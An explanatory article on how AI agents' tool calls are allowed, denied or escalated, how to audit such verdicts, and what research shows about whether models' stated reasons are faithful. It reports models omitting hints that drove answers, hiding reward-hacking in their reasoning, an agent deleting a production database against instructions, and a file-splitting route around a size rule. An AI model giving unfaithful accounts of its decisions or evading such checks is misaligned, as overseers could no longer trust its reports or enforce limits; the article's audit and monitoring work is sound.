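# Checking AI agents' permission decisions without relying on the model's explanation

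## How an agent's action comes to be allowed, denied or referred to a person

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email, and other software carries them out. The model can choose badly, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, so operators put a permission check between the choice and the act. The check ends in one of three verdicts: *allow*, *deny*, or *ask*, where ask means that a person must approve first. (Some systems label the last one review, prompt or escalate.)

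In most designs, something other than the model decides whether an agent's action goes through. People still tend to ask the agent for the reason, and its answer usually sounds plausible. Even where the model does decide, researchers have found explanations that omit factors that influenced the decision. The alternative is to examine whatever made the decision and the records it left.

### From proposal to execution

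A language model only produces output for other software to read. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes a contract in which the developer lists the available tools and the inputs each one takes, and the model chooses among them. When the model chooses a tool, its reply contains a *tool call*, a structured request to run that tool. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the request's fields as an identifier, the tool's name and an object holding the arguments. The tool has not run yet. Joshi (2026) calls the reply "a request, not a decision" in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of the design decisions in the program around the model (the harness).

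Suppose the model has written a call to an email tool, with a recipient and an attachment. Before running it, the harness sends the call to the *gate*, the point in the software that every covered action must pass and where the verdict takes effect. The gate passes it to a *policy engine*, software outside the model that applies written rules to a proposed action and returns a verdict. In Oathpost, a permission system that Shaw built and describes in *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026), the engine receives the caller's role and identity, the tool, the arguments, the destination and a few counters of recent calls. It evaluates every rule, even after one fails, and returns pass, fail or not applicable for each.

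The harness runs the tool if the decision is "allow", blocks it if the decision is "deny", and waits for a person if the decision is "ask". The model then gets a message back, which may be all it learns about a denial. In the access-control system of *MetaPermit* (2026), the gate returns a denial to the agent as a synthetic tool result, with feedback specific to the rule that applied. Even a model that explains the denial correctly from such feedback is only repeating what it was told, and without feedback it has to guess why the action was denied.

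A gate can check only the actions it covers. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. The search has usually finished before the developer's program receives the reply, so a gate inside that program is too late to stop it. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lets users attach hooks, which are scripts that run at fixed points and can block a tool call. Anthropic notes that when a user mentions a file with an @ sign, the file is added to the prompt without a tool call, so the hook that guards file reading doesn't run.

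An instruction in the prompt does not reliably block an action. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, separates hard enforcement, which is deterministic, from soft enforcement, which depends on a model's behaviour and carries no guarantee. Baracaldo calls asking the model to obey a rule "Pretty Please" enforcement, and blames it for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database after being clearly told to change nothing.

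A logged verdict doesn't show whether the action ran. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested Oathpost in 70 runs with crashes, network cuts and full disks, 155,946 requests in all. Every verdict that reached a client was in the log. But the log also held 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer, and 4,548 verdicts reached the client after its two-second deadline. An auditor who finds "allow" in the log therefore can't conclude that the agent sent the email. A denied action may also have run, because Oathpost has an observe mode for trying out a policy, in which it records a denial but lets the action run.

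### Who or what decides

Decisions made by a written rule leave the best record. Oathpost records the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an identifier that ties the record to the request. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), which describes agents that improve programs by trial and selection, prints a shorter record from the log of a blocked file read. The final decision was DENY and the handler was `no_evaluator_access`, a rule that keeps agents away from the script that scores them. Both records contain a *decision reason*, which identifies the rule, setting, classifier or person responsible and is recorded by whatever made the decision. A *model explanation* is a model's written account of why something was done, allowed or refused. An explanation is *faithful* if it names the factors that produced the decision.

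A *classifier* is a second model that judges the proposed action and returns a verdict in place of a person. Claude Code uses one in its auto mode. According to Anthropic, when the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually receives the label of the rule the action matched, such as "[Data Exfiltration]", and no written explanation. This label is a weaker decision reason than a rule match, because it is itself a model's judgement and can't be confirmed the way a file size can be checked against a 20 MB limit. Claude Code also denies an action when Anthropic's server does the reviewing and returns no verdict, for instance because the check timed out. A log that recorded both kinds of denial as "blocked by classifier" would not show which ones involved a judgement.

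When a person decides whether to allow an agent's action, the record can include both the agent's proposal and the person's decision, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes storing them together. In Claude Code, someone who chooses "No" can type a comment, which Anthropic says the software sends to the model as the reason for the denial. Without a comment, there may be no record of the person's reason.

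A person's approval can also become a rule. Choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command saves a rule that allows matching commands from then on. SEAgent, the system in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), has a similar option that writes a new policy for the exact flow of information the person approved. It can therefore be false to say that a person approved an action, even if they approved an identical one earlier, because a saved rule may have allowed it.

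The agent itself may also decline, or stop and ask, before it has proposed anything to a gate. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) gives the main loop of its agent runtime as pseudocode. If the model's reply contains no tool call, the loop returns the reply and ends before reaching the line that writes a permission event. The only record is then the conversation, plus whatever the model's provider reports about why the reply stopped (Anthropic's interface has a separate code for refusals). Claude Code, however, gives the model a tool for asking the user multiple-choice questions. Hooks can log a question asked through that tool because it is a tool call, but the same question in plain prose leaves no permission record.

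A missing decision record does not prove that the agent never attempted an action. In Shaw's testing of Oathpost, when an argument contained an integer of 2^53 or more, the hook for coding agents failed to serialise it and never queried the policy engine. Sessions set to refuse when no verdict is available refused the call, but no decision record existed. The log looks the same as if the agent had never tried, but the conversation contains the tool call.

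### A policy for emailing files

Suppose a firm lets an agent email files under four rules.

- R1: deny if the file is confidential and the recipient is outside the firm.
- R2: ask if the recipient is outside the firm.
- R3: allow if the recipient is inside the firm.
- R4: deny if the attachment exceeds 20 MB.

Deny outranks ask, ask outranks allow, and a request that matches no rule gets a denial. Write M for the set of rules whose conditions a request meets. The verdict is then

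- deny, if M contains R1 or R4, or if M is empty;
- ask, if M contains R2 but neither R1 nor R4;
- allow, if M contains R3 and nothing else.

A *determining rule* is one that matched the request and produced the verdict. When an action is denied only because no rule allowed it, the denial is a *default denial* and has no determining rule.

| Request | Rules matched | Verdict | Decision reason | Plausible but wrong model explanation |
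|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential 2 MB salary sheet to a colleague | R3 | allow | R3: recipient inside | "She is cleared to see salary data." |
| Ordinary 1 MB agenda to a supplier | R2 | ask | R2: recipient outside | "I wanted to be sure the agenda was final." |
| Ordinary 26 MB product video to a client | R2, R4 | deny | R4: attachment over 20 MB | "Policy doesn't let me share this file outside the firm." |
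| Ordinary 1 MB agenda to an address the directory can't place | none | deny | No rule matched | "A rule blocks that address." |

The explanation for the video is the most dangerous of these because it is nearly right. The policy has rules about outsiders, and one of them matched. But changing one fact at a time shows that the explanation is wrong. If the same video is sent to a colleague, the verdict is still deny, since R4 outranks R3. If it is compressed to 15 MB and sent to the client, the verdict becomes ask. A user who believed the agent would route the video through a colleague and be denied again.

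The salary sheet went out because the recipient works at the firm. No rule mentions clearance, and an ordinary file would have gone out too. The remark about the agenda wrongly attributes the pause to the model's own caution, when R2 required it.

Two determining rules can also apply at once. For example, sending a confidential 26 MB file to a client meets the conditions of both R1 and R4. An explanation that mentions only the size is true but incomplete, and a user who shrinks the file in response will get a second denial.

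The decision depends as much on how an engine combines rules as on the rules themselves. SEAgent stops at the first policy that matches. If an engine applied R1 to R4 that way, in the order above, a 26 MB video to a colleague would reach R3 before R4 and be sent. The permission proxy in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) avoids this by giving priority to the most restrictive matching rule. This approach seems easier to specify than to build. Joshi's checklist for harnesses includes "refusals decided first", but the harness Joshi built failed that item.

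Systems also differ in what they do when no rule matches. This policy denies the email by default, which can happen only when the lookup returns neither inside nor outside the firm, since every other recipient matches R2 or R3. In that case, SEAgent would allow the email, the proxy for user-written policies would ask a person, and the permission layer in *Where Autonomy Belongs* would pass the call on to whatever permission system the host program has.

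### Four questions about one verdict

Someone checking the denied video from the earlier example could be trying to establish any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Here the policy engine gave the verdict, through R4. In a working product, the deciding component can take work to identify. Anthropic lists six successive steps in Claude Code's permission check, from hooks to a developer's own code, that can settle a call. A record made at the time is enough if it identifies the component. If it contains only "denied", a reviewer has to reconstruct which component decided or rely on the model for the answer.

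*Replay* checks whether the same inputs give the same verdict by rerunning the recorded inputs through the recorded version of the policy. It needs a deterministic engine and a complete record. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of agents, requires both. Evaluation must give the same result for a given input and policy version, and the decision must store the rule version. If "26 MB, outside, not confidential" and the policy version are on file, anybody can rerun the video request and get a denial from R4. A classifier isn't guaranteed to repeat its verdict, and a person's decision can't be replayed.

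Replaying a decision can't show whether its inputs were true. Suppose an employee forgot to mark an acquisition plan as confidential, and the agent tries to email it to a banker. R2 matches and R1 doesn't, so the engine asks someone, who approves. The file should never have been sent, but the record is complete and every replay returns "ask", because replay reuses the same false label.

An *authoritative fact* helps because it comes from a source the model doesn't write, such as the file server's own record of who may see the document. The server can be wrong too, but nothing the agent says can change its record. Jin and colleagues describe a check that lacks such a fact. Their illustrative support agent may send a customer a reply if its confidence is at least 0.9, but the model supplies the confidence figure as one of the arguments, so the engine correctly applies the threshold to a number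 the model made up. The proxy for user-written policies has a related weakness. A model labels each tool from its name, description and input format, without looking at the arguments of any particular call. Low confidence triggers a prompt to the user, but a confident wrong label can still cause the proxy to apply the wrong rule.

The policy itself may be wrong. R4 presumably exists for a reason, perhaps to spare the mail server or to stop bulk copying of the firm's files. If the aim was to stop bulk copying, the rule is a poor one, because an agent can split a 26 MB archive into two 13 MB halves and mail both to a colleague. Both emails are allowed, with R3 as the determining rule, and both verdicts are reproducible and based on true inputs. The log doesn't record what the firm intended, so somebody has to ask the people who wrote the rule.

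## Experiments on whether models report what decided their answers

When a log entry contains only "denied", the easiest way to learn more is to ask the model. Since 2023 researchers have tested how accurate such explanations are, mostly with multiple-choice questions, because they can add something that influences the model's answer and then check whether its explanation mentions it. In nearly all of this work, the model explains its own decision. This is a more favourable case than asking a model to explain a policy engine's verdict, because that decision was made outside the model.

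Most of the experiments examine the *chain of thought*, the text a model generates before its final answer. A few examine explanations written for a reader. Someone who asks about a blocked email usually gets such an explanation and may never see the chain of thought.

### The hint experiment

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the standard procedure:

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer, say B.
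2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The hint might be that a Stanford professor who is an expert in the subject believes the answer is D.
3. Keep the case only if the answer moved from B to D. If the model stays with B or switches to C, nothing shows that it followed the hint.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of kept cases in which the model acknowledges the hint. Nobody can look up a model's true reason for an answer, but the two prompts differ only in the hint, so a switch to D is good evidence that the hint caused it. The switch could also be chance, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. Young set the models' sampling randomness to zero to limit this.

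This kind of experiment goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the ordering and instead justified whichever answer the model had picked.

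Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought. They cut the chain of thought short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. The degree of dependence varied considerably between tasks. It also varied with model size. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* reports that a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its chain of thought more than smaller and larger models from the same developer did. A chain of thought can pass this test and fail the hint test, because reasoning that leads to the answer may still omit something that influenced it.

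The best-known figures come from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), who used six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and the open model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate honesty. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

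### Why the rates differ so much

Young's replication tested 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 498 questions from MMLU, a broad exam, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of the scored cases, the model had switched to the hinted answer. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the overall rate was 69.7%. Model size explained almost none of the variation.

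DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young offers three possible reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the available version of the model may have changed, and the scoring was different. The two studies can't show how much each contributed.

The choice of scoring method alone can change the result substantially. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three scorers to the same 10,276 chains of thought. A list of 38 keyword patterns found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three models to review the cases without a match raised that to 82.6%. The third scorer, Claude Sonnet 4, was instructed to decide whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, and it classified 69.7% of the chains that way.

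| Hint | Cases | Keywords plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

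The scorers disagree mostly about chains of thought that mention the hint without naming it as the cause of the answer. For example, a chain of thought can note that a professor prefers D, then give a calculation as the reason for its answer. Among the professor cases, 883 passed with the keywords and panel but failed with Sonnet, and only 2 did the reverse. The choice of scorer also changes how the models rank, with Qwen3.5-27B dropping from first place to seventh.

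The stricter standard is closer to what an auditor needs, because an explanation that mentions the real cause and then attributes the answer to something else is still misleading. But Sonnet is also a model, so its judgements may be wrong, and Young compared the scorers with one another, not with human labels. It is safest to conclude that omission is common in every version of the test, and that no single percentage describes how often a given model omits the real cause.

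Whether a model acknowledges a hint also seems to depend on whether the hint looks harmful or helpful. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

### What reaches the reader

Young (2026), *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compares the chain of thought with the final answer in the same runs. Of 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted wrong answer, words related to the hint appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4%, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the final answer in 0.5%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, these words appeared in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 final answers.

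Anyone who sees only the answers would miss most of this, but two features of the method probably widen the gap. First, the keywords include ordinary words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", and a chain of thought thousands of words long has many more chances to contain one by accident. Second, the prompt, as Young describes it, told the model to select one answer and didn't ask for reasons. A reply of little more than "D" leaves out the professor along with everything else. A separate question, and the one that matters for permission decisions, is what these models would have written if someone had then asked "Why D?"

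### Is an omission a false explanation?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model computes with billions of numbers at once, so any description in sentences must leave out most of the computation. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, finding that at least 80% of the chains of thought that followed a hint did not mention it. They then ran two other tests on the chains of thought that had failed to mention the hint.

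One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain of thought had contributed to it. In many settings, more than 20% of the chains of thought that had failed for leaving out the hint passed this test, and in one setting 60% did. The other test altered the model's parameters to make it unlearn a single reasoning step, then checked whether its answer changed. For one of the models, at least half of the failed chains of thought that could be tested this way had a step that affected the answer. So a chain of thought can leave out the hint and still contribute to the answer.

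Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the professor was close to 90% for Google's gemma-3-4b, but below 50% for the other two models. When hints were hidden in tags or in the layout of the examples, extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention. They take it as a sign that a model leaves a hint out for brevity when extra samples do turn up mentions of it.

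*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how hidden information can influence a model's answer even when its written reasoning looks sound. The model makes many small choices as it reasons, and the hidden information can bias them one at a time. Each sentence still looks sensible, so a reader who checks the logic finds no error.

This is a good argument against calling every such text an invention. It helps less when someone's request has just been refused, because that person reads only one explanation, not sixteen, and acts on it. An incomplete reason can mislead them as badly as a false one, as with the oversized file that was also confidential.

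### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can also compare a model's text with its activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it runs. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Barez and colleagues summarise two of their cases. In one, the prompt included a trigonometry problem and gave 4 as the answer. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. The analysis showed that it had worked backwards from the supplied answer, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4.

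In the other case, the model added 36 and 59. Internally, it combined a route that worked like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size with one that calculated. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, as taught in school. No hint was involved, and there was nothing to hide. Most likely, the model had seen plenty of text about how people add but had little access to how it adds. If so, it would be unsurprising for a model to give a wrong account of an ordinary decision.

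In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how early a model settles on its answer. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that read the model's activations partway through a chain of thought and predict the final answer. They also cut off the chain of thought at various points and made the model answer immediately. Finally, they had another model judge whether the same partial text had reached an answer yet.

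On MMLU questions, which mostly need recall, the probes could predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B almost from the start, long before a reader could predict them from the text. The researchers measured this mismatch by comparing how fast the probe and the reader improved over the chain of thought, with zero meaning they improved at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the harder GPQA questions. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.435 and 0.227, so about half of its mismatch remained on the harder questions.

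Stopping the model as soon as the probe's confidence was high cut the text by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. This suggests that the probe was not just picking up information the model never uses. Much of the later text on easy questions was therefore unnecessary for the answer, although it read like deliberation. Signs of doubt were more trustworthy, because backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probes also registered a large shift.

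### What the text is still good for

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asks whether a chain of thought contains enough information to monitor a model in practice, even if it leaves things out. METR starts from the premise that a model can use a simple hint, such as "the answer is A", without writing anything down, so there is no reason to expect the hint to appear in the text. A complicated hint takes written steps to work out, and those steps should be visible.

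METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard maths problems that have whole-number answers, so that guessing wouldn't work, and kept only problems the model had failed in all ten attempts. It then gave the model clues of varying difficulty. One was a software change note that gave the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. A chain of thought passed if it mentioned the clue or showed every major step of working it out. Among 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found three that plausibly failed.

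It also built a detector, a model that read the problem, the chain of thought and the answer but never saw the clue. The detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, and about 99% when the clue was trivial. It cleared 96.2% of the runs that didn't use one. Dhoot reports a similar split between simple and complex hints across 11 models from 6 families in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*.

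These are strong results for monitoring, with some limits. METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. False alarms can also outnumber correct detections when the behaviour is rare. If 100 runs in 10,000 used a clue, the detector would flag about 99 of those and about 376 that did not use one. Finally, the detector can be used to answer only one yes-or-no question chosen beforehand, but a person reviewing a denial wants to know which of several possible factors was responsible.

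The evidence for explanations written for readers comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They were looking for a measure that doesn't depend on tricking the model, because newer models fall for hints less often. Theirs tests whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. A model receives, say, a patient's details, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its decision. A second model then predicts the first one's decision about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the accuracy without it and A₁ the accuracy with it, the score is

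(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. An observer who goes from 70% to 79% scores 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

The scores ran from 11% to 37% across 7,000 pairs of cases and 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The deciding model's own explanations also helped more than those from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some access to their own criteria that an outsider lacks.

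But about 5% to 15% of each model's explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the men and women were swapped.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input to change their own decision, then tested whether the edit worked. Larger models did better. Prompts that supplied a rationale to guide the edit led to smaller edits that more closely matched human ideas of the relevant evidence, but those edits were less faithful to what the model relied on. People judging explanations by how reasonable they sound would therefore have preferred the less faithful ones.

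### Refusals and reasons for rejection

Few studies directly test whether the reasons a model gives for refusing caused the refusal. Most only describe refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), for example, sorted refusals by the grounds they give. Claude Opus 4.6 appealed to ethics in 92% of its refusals, and GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. These counts can't show whether an ethical consideration produced a refusal.

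In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) held the chain of thought fixed in four open models, which removed much of the variation in whether the model refused. The text therefore influences the decision. In models trained on another model's outputs, small differences in the first sentence could completely determine whether the model refused. When that happens, reasons given later in the text may come after the decision.

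*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that "I don't know" and "I shouldn't" refusals share a dominant pattern in the model's activations. The paper interprets this as the model first committing to refuse in both cases, then specifying which kind of refusal to give. If so, the model's stated reason for refusing would be partly determined after that commitment, though the study doesn't test whether the stated reasons are wrong.

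*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of a denial's stated reason, though it uses films and people rather than permission requests. Models chose between candidates with short profiles, then said which one they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. Rastogi added the missing fact and asked again. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B said it had ruled out a 1921 film because the profile didn't mention the director's death. The model switched to that film when Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death, but not when he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, so the stated reason did affect the choice in this case.

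The results across many cases are mixed. With three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 387 questions, supplying the named fact moved the choice more than an irrelevant sentence did. Where only one of the two moved the choice, it was the named fact about 3.6 times as often. The effect was not significant in three other models, nor in the first three when they had six candidates instead of four. Rastogi's most robust finding, which was unrelated to the models' reasons, was that an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when attached to the rejected rival than to a candidate the model hadn't mentioned.

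About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the fact that the model called missing. A reviewer can catch these errors without knowing anything about the model's internals. For example, if a model says it refused because the request had no ticket number, the reviewer can check the request.

An early version of Rastogi's scoring software sometimes recorded the model as choosing an option it had just rejected. This error affected 17.1% of the responses he could check and would have increased the number of significant results from four to six if it had not been corrected.

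### From quiz questions to permission decisions

None of these experiments asked a model to explain a permission verdict. How much carries over depends on what gave the verdict.

If a policy engine made the permission decision, the main conclusion doesn't depend on the experiments, because the model sees only the engine's message. Mayne and colleagues found that models have an advantage over outsiders in explaining their own decisions, but an agent explaining the verdict of an engine or a separate classifier is itself an outsider. It may still relay a clear denial message correctly. Young's comparison of answers with chains of thought gives some reason to doubt that it always will, but those prompts didn't ask for an explanation, so how reliably agents relay denial messages remains untested.

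A classifier that writes a reason for its own verdict is much closer to the hint experiment. The equivalent of the professor's hint could be a line in the attachment that reads "Cleared by the legal department". If the classifier denies the email without that line and allows it with the line, but explains that the recipient is a trusted partner, its explanation omits what changed the verdict. Many different models failed in this way on quiz questions, so it would be surprising if classifiers never did. Some products don't show the classifier the agent's own prose, which removes one source of such cues.

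These rates don't carry over to permission checks. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in one study and 75% in another, even though both used multiple-choice questions, and permission checks differ from those questions in ways that could raise or lower it. A classifier usually has a written policy in front of it, so it has something correct to cite, but a plausible wrong rule is always available too, like the rule about outsiders in the case of the video. The models also differ, since many of the tests used small or older ones.

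METR's reassuring result applies best to decisions that require reasoning in writing, which might include tracing whether a long chain of commands would expose a password. Judging whether an address is outside the firm takes no written steps, so the experiments with simple hints and easy questions are a better guide for that decision. They suggest that the written reasoning may leave out what caused the decision, or may be produced after the model has already decided.

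The tasks in Mayne and colleagues' study look most like permission checks, since each has a handful of recorded attributes and two possible answers. If the study's figures held for a classifier, its explanations would help users guess the next verdict but would leave most of their wrong guesses uncorrected.

Even a well-measured rate is little help in judging one particular denial. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labeled more than 1,000 individual chains of thought. They judged 185 of the 790 that led to a correct answer to be unfaithful, and 204 of the 393 that led to a wrong one. So a verdict can be correct even when the reason given for it is unfaithful. The experts usually agreed with each other, but they had only the text to go on and would probably miss a coherent account of the wrong cause.

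In a position paper on self-consistency, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest treating a model's descriptions of itself as claims about its behaviour and comparing them with what it does. "I would have allowed the video if it had been under 20 MB" is such a claim. One can check this by sending the same request with a 15 MB file. If a model gives the verdict, the request should be sent several times, because both decisions and explanations can vary between identical runs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes. The verdict on the smaller file is "ask", not "allow", so the claim is wrong, even though the file's size did cause the denial.

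## What can be proved about a rule engine's verdict

A policy engine computes its verdict from written rules, so anyone with the rules and the inputs can recompute it and see which rules produced it. With a model, researchers have to run experiments to find out what influenced a decision. Engineers have also proved that some properties of one policy engine hold for every request it could receive.

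### Replaying a verdict

The verdict v is a function of four things:

v = f(q, d, s, p)

Here q is the request, d the facts the engine looked up, s the state left by earlier actions, and p the version of the policy. The function f is the engine's procedure for evaluating rules and combining the results. If f is deterministic and the record contains all four inputs, replay must return v. If an input is missing, an auditor has to substitute its current value, and the replayed verdict may differ even though nothing went wrong.

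When the email policy stopped the 26 MB video, the request contained the recipient and the file's name, but the size came from the file server. If the log kept only the request, and someone has since compressed the file to 15 MB, replay returns "ask". It also returns "ask" if the firm has since raised the limit to 30 MB and the log doesn't identify the old version of the policy.

Commercial engines have more inputs to record. Bedrock AgentCore is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes the service's Policy feature, which attaches a policy engine to a gateway that intercepts tool calls. Customers write the rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language, or in Dogwood, a newer language that extends it. According to AWS, a rule can use the caller's identity, the call's arguments, the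 time, the session history and a score from a guardrail, a filter that rates text for things like violent content.

A replay has to use the recorded time and score, since both may have changed by the audit. If a rule forbids messages that score above 0.7 for violence, replaying a recorded score of 0.72 confirms that the engine applied the threshold, but it is no evidence that the message was violent.

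The gateway can also run a customer's own code, called an interceptor, before it evaluates the rules. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that this code can add information to the request. The log therefore needs the request as the engine received it, which may not be what the agent sent. The log also needs the policy version, because the time of a decision doesn't always show which version applied. AgentCore takes a few seconds to apply a rule change, and a request in that interval could have been evaluated under either version.

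State is the hardest input to preserve. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports an example in which an agent may transfer at most $5,000 in total, and three requests to transfer $2,000 arrive at once. If the rule adds up requests, the running totals are $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and the engine denies the third. If the rule adds up responses, the engine allows all three because no transfer has completed yet and the total is still zero. Replay reproduces either outcome only if the record preserves the order of events.

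According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, AgentCore records the exact timestamp it used to order each request. When a customer adds or changes a history-based rule, AgentCore also ends the sessions open under the old rules, so no session's history mixes two versions of them.

### The evidence each verdict needs

Replay uses the whole record, but confirming a verdict often requires only part of it, and how much depends on the verdict. In the email policy, R1 denies sending confidential files to outsiders, R2 requires asking about any file to an outsider, R3 allows sending any file to a colleague, and R4 denies attachments over 20 MB.

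| Verdict | Example | Must match | Must not match | Sufficient facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny, by a rule | 26 MB video to a client | R4 | – | 26 MB |
| Ask | 1 MB agenda to a supplier | R2 | R1, R4 | Outside, not confidential, 1 MB |
| Allow | 2 MB salary sheet to a colleague | R3 | R1, R2, R4 | Inside, 2 MB |
| Deny, by default | 1 MB agenda to an address the directory can't place | – | R1, R2, R3, R4 | Neither inside nor outside, 1 MB |

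A denial by a rule is the easiest verdict to confirm, because nothing outranks a matching deny rule. Even if the recipient, the label and the other three rules were missing from the record of the video, the denial would still be certain.

An allow verdict is harder to prove, because the checker has to rule out every deny and ask rule. For the salary sheet, the recipient's employment at the firm satisfies R3 and rules out R1 and R2. The checker doesn't need the confidentiality label, but it does need a guarantee that R1, R2 and R4 are the only deny and ask rules in that version, because a deny rule missing from its copy could reverse the verdict.

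To check a default denial, the checker needs the whole policy, mostly to confirm the reason. Once R2 and R3 have failed, the email can't go out whether or not R1 or R4 matched, so R2 and R3 are enough to confirm the denial. But without R1 and R4, the checker can't tell whether R4 also matched, and the sender doesn't know whether to correct the address, shrink the file or do both.

All of this assumes that a rule either matches or doesn't, but evaluating it can also produce an error. Suppose the file server returns no size for a 26 MB video addressed to a colleague. R4 then can't be evaluated, because there is no size to compare with 20 MB. Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, even one that forbids something, so R3 would apply and the video would go out.

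The reason for this choice, according to Cedar's documentation, is that if any error led to a denial, an application that worked well with 100 rules could start refusing everything because of a mistake in the 101st. Cedar returns the errors along with the verdict, and an application can refuse the request if there are any. A checker confirming an allow should therefore also get the list of errors, and treat the verdict as suspect if the list isn't empty.

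### Deleting a rule to test whether it was responsible

A rule can match a request without being responsible for the verdict. One way to check is to delete the rule, rerun the request and see whether the verdict changes. R2 and R4 both match the request to send the video to the client. Deleting R2 doesn't change the verdict, but deleting R4 changes it from deny to ask, so only R4 was responsible.

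The test fails when two rules would each have been enough to produce the verdict. An email sending a confidential 26 MB file to a client matches R1, R2 and R4. If either R1 or R4 is removed, the other still denies the email, so neither counts as a cause under the test, even though together they are the whole reason for the denial. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

Deleting both rules at once changes the verdict to "ask", so one remedy is to look for the smallest set of rules whose removal changes the verdict. The number of possible sets doubles with every rule, so trying them all is impractical for a long policy. In a policy where deny always wins, no search is needed, because the rules responsible for a denial are the deny rules that matched.

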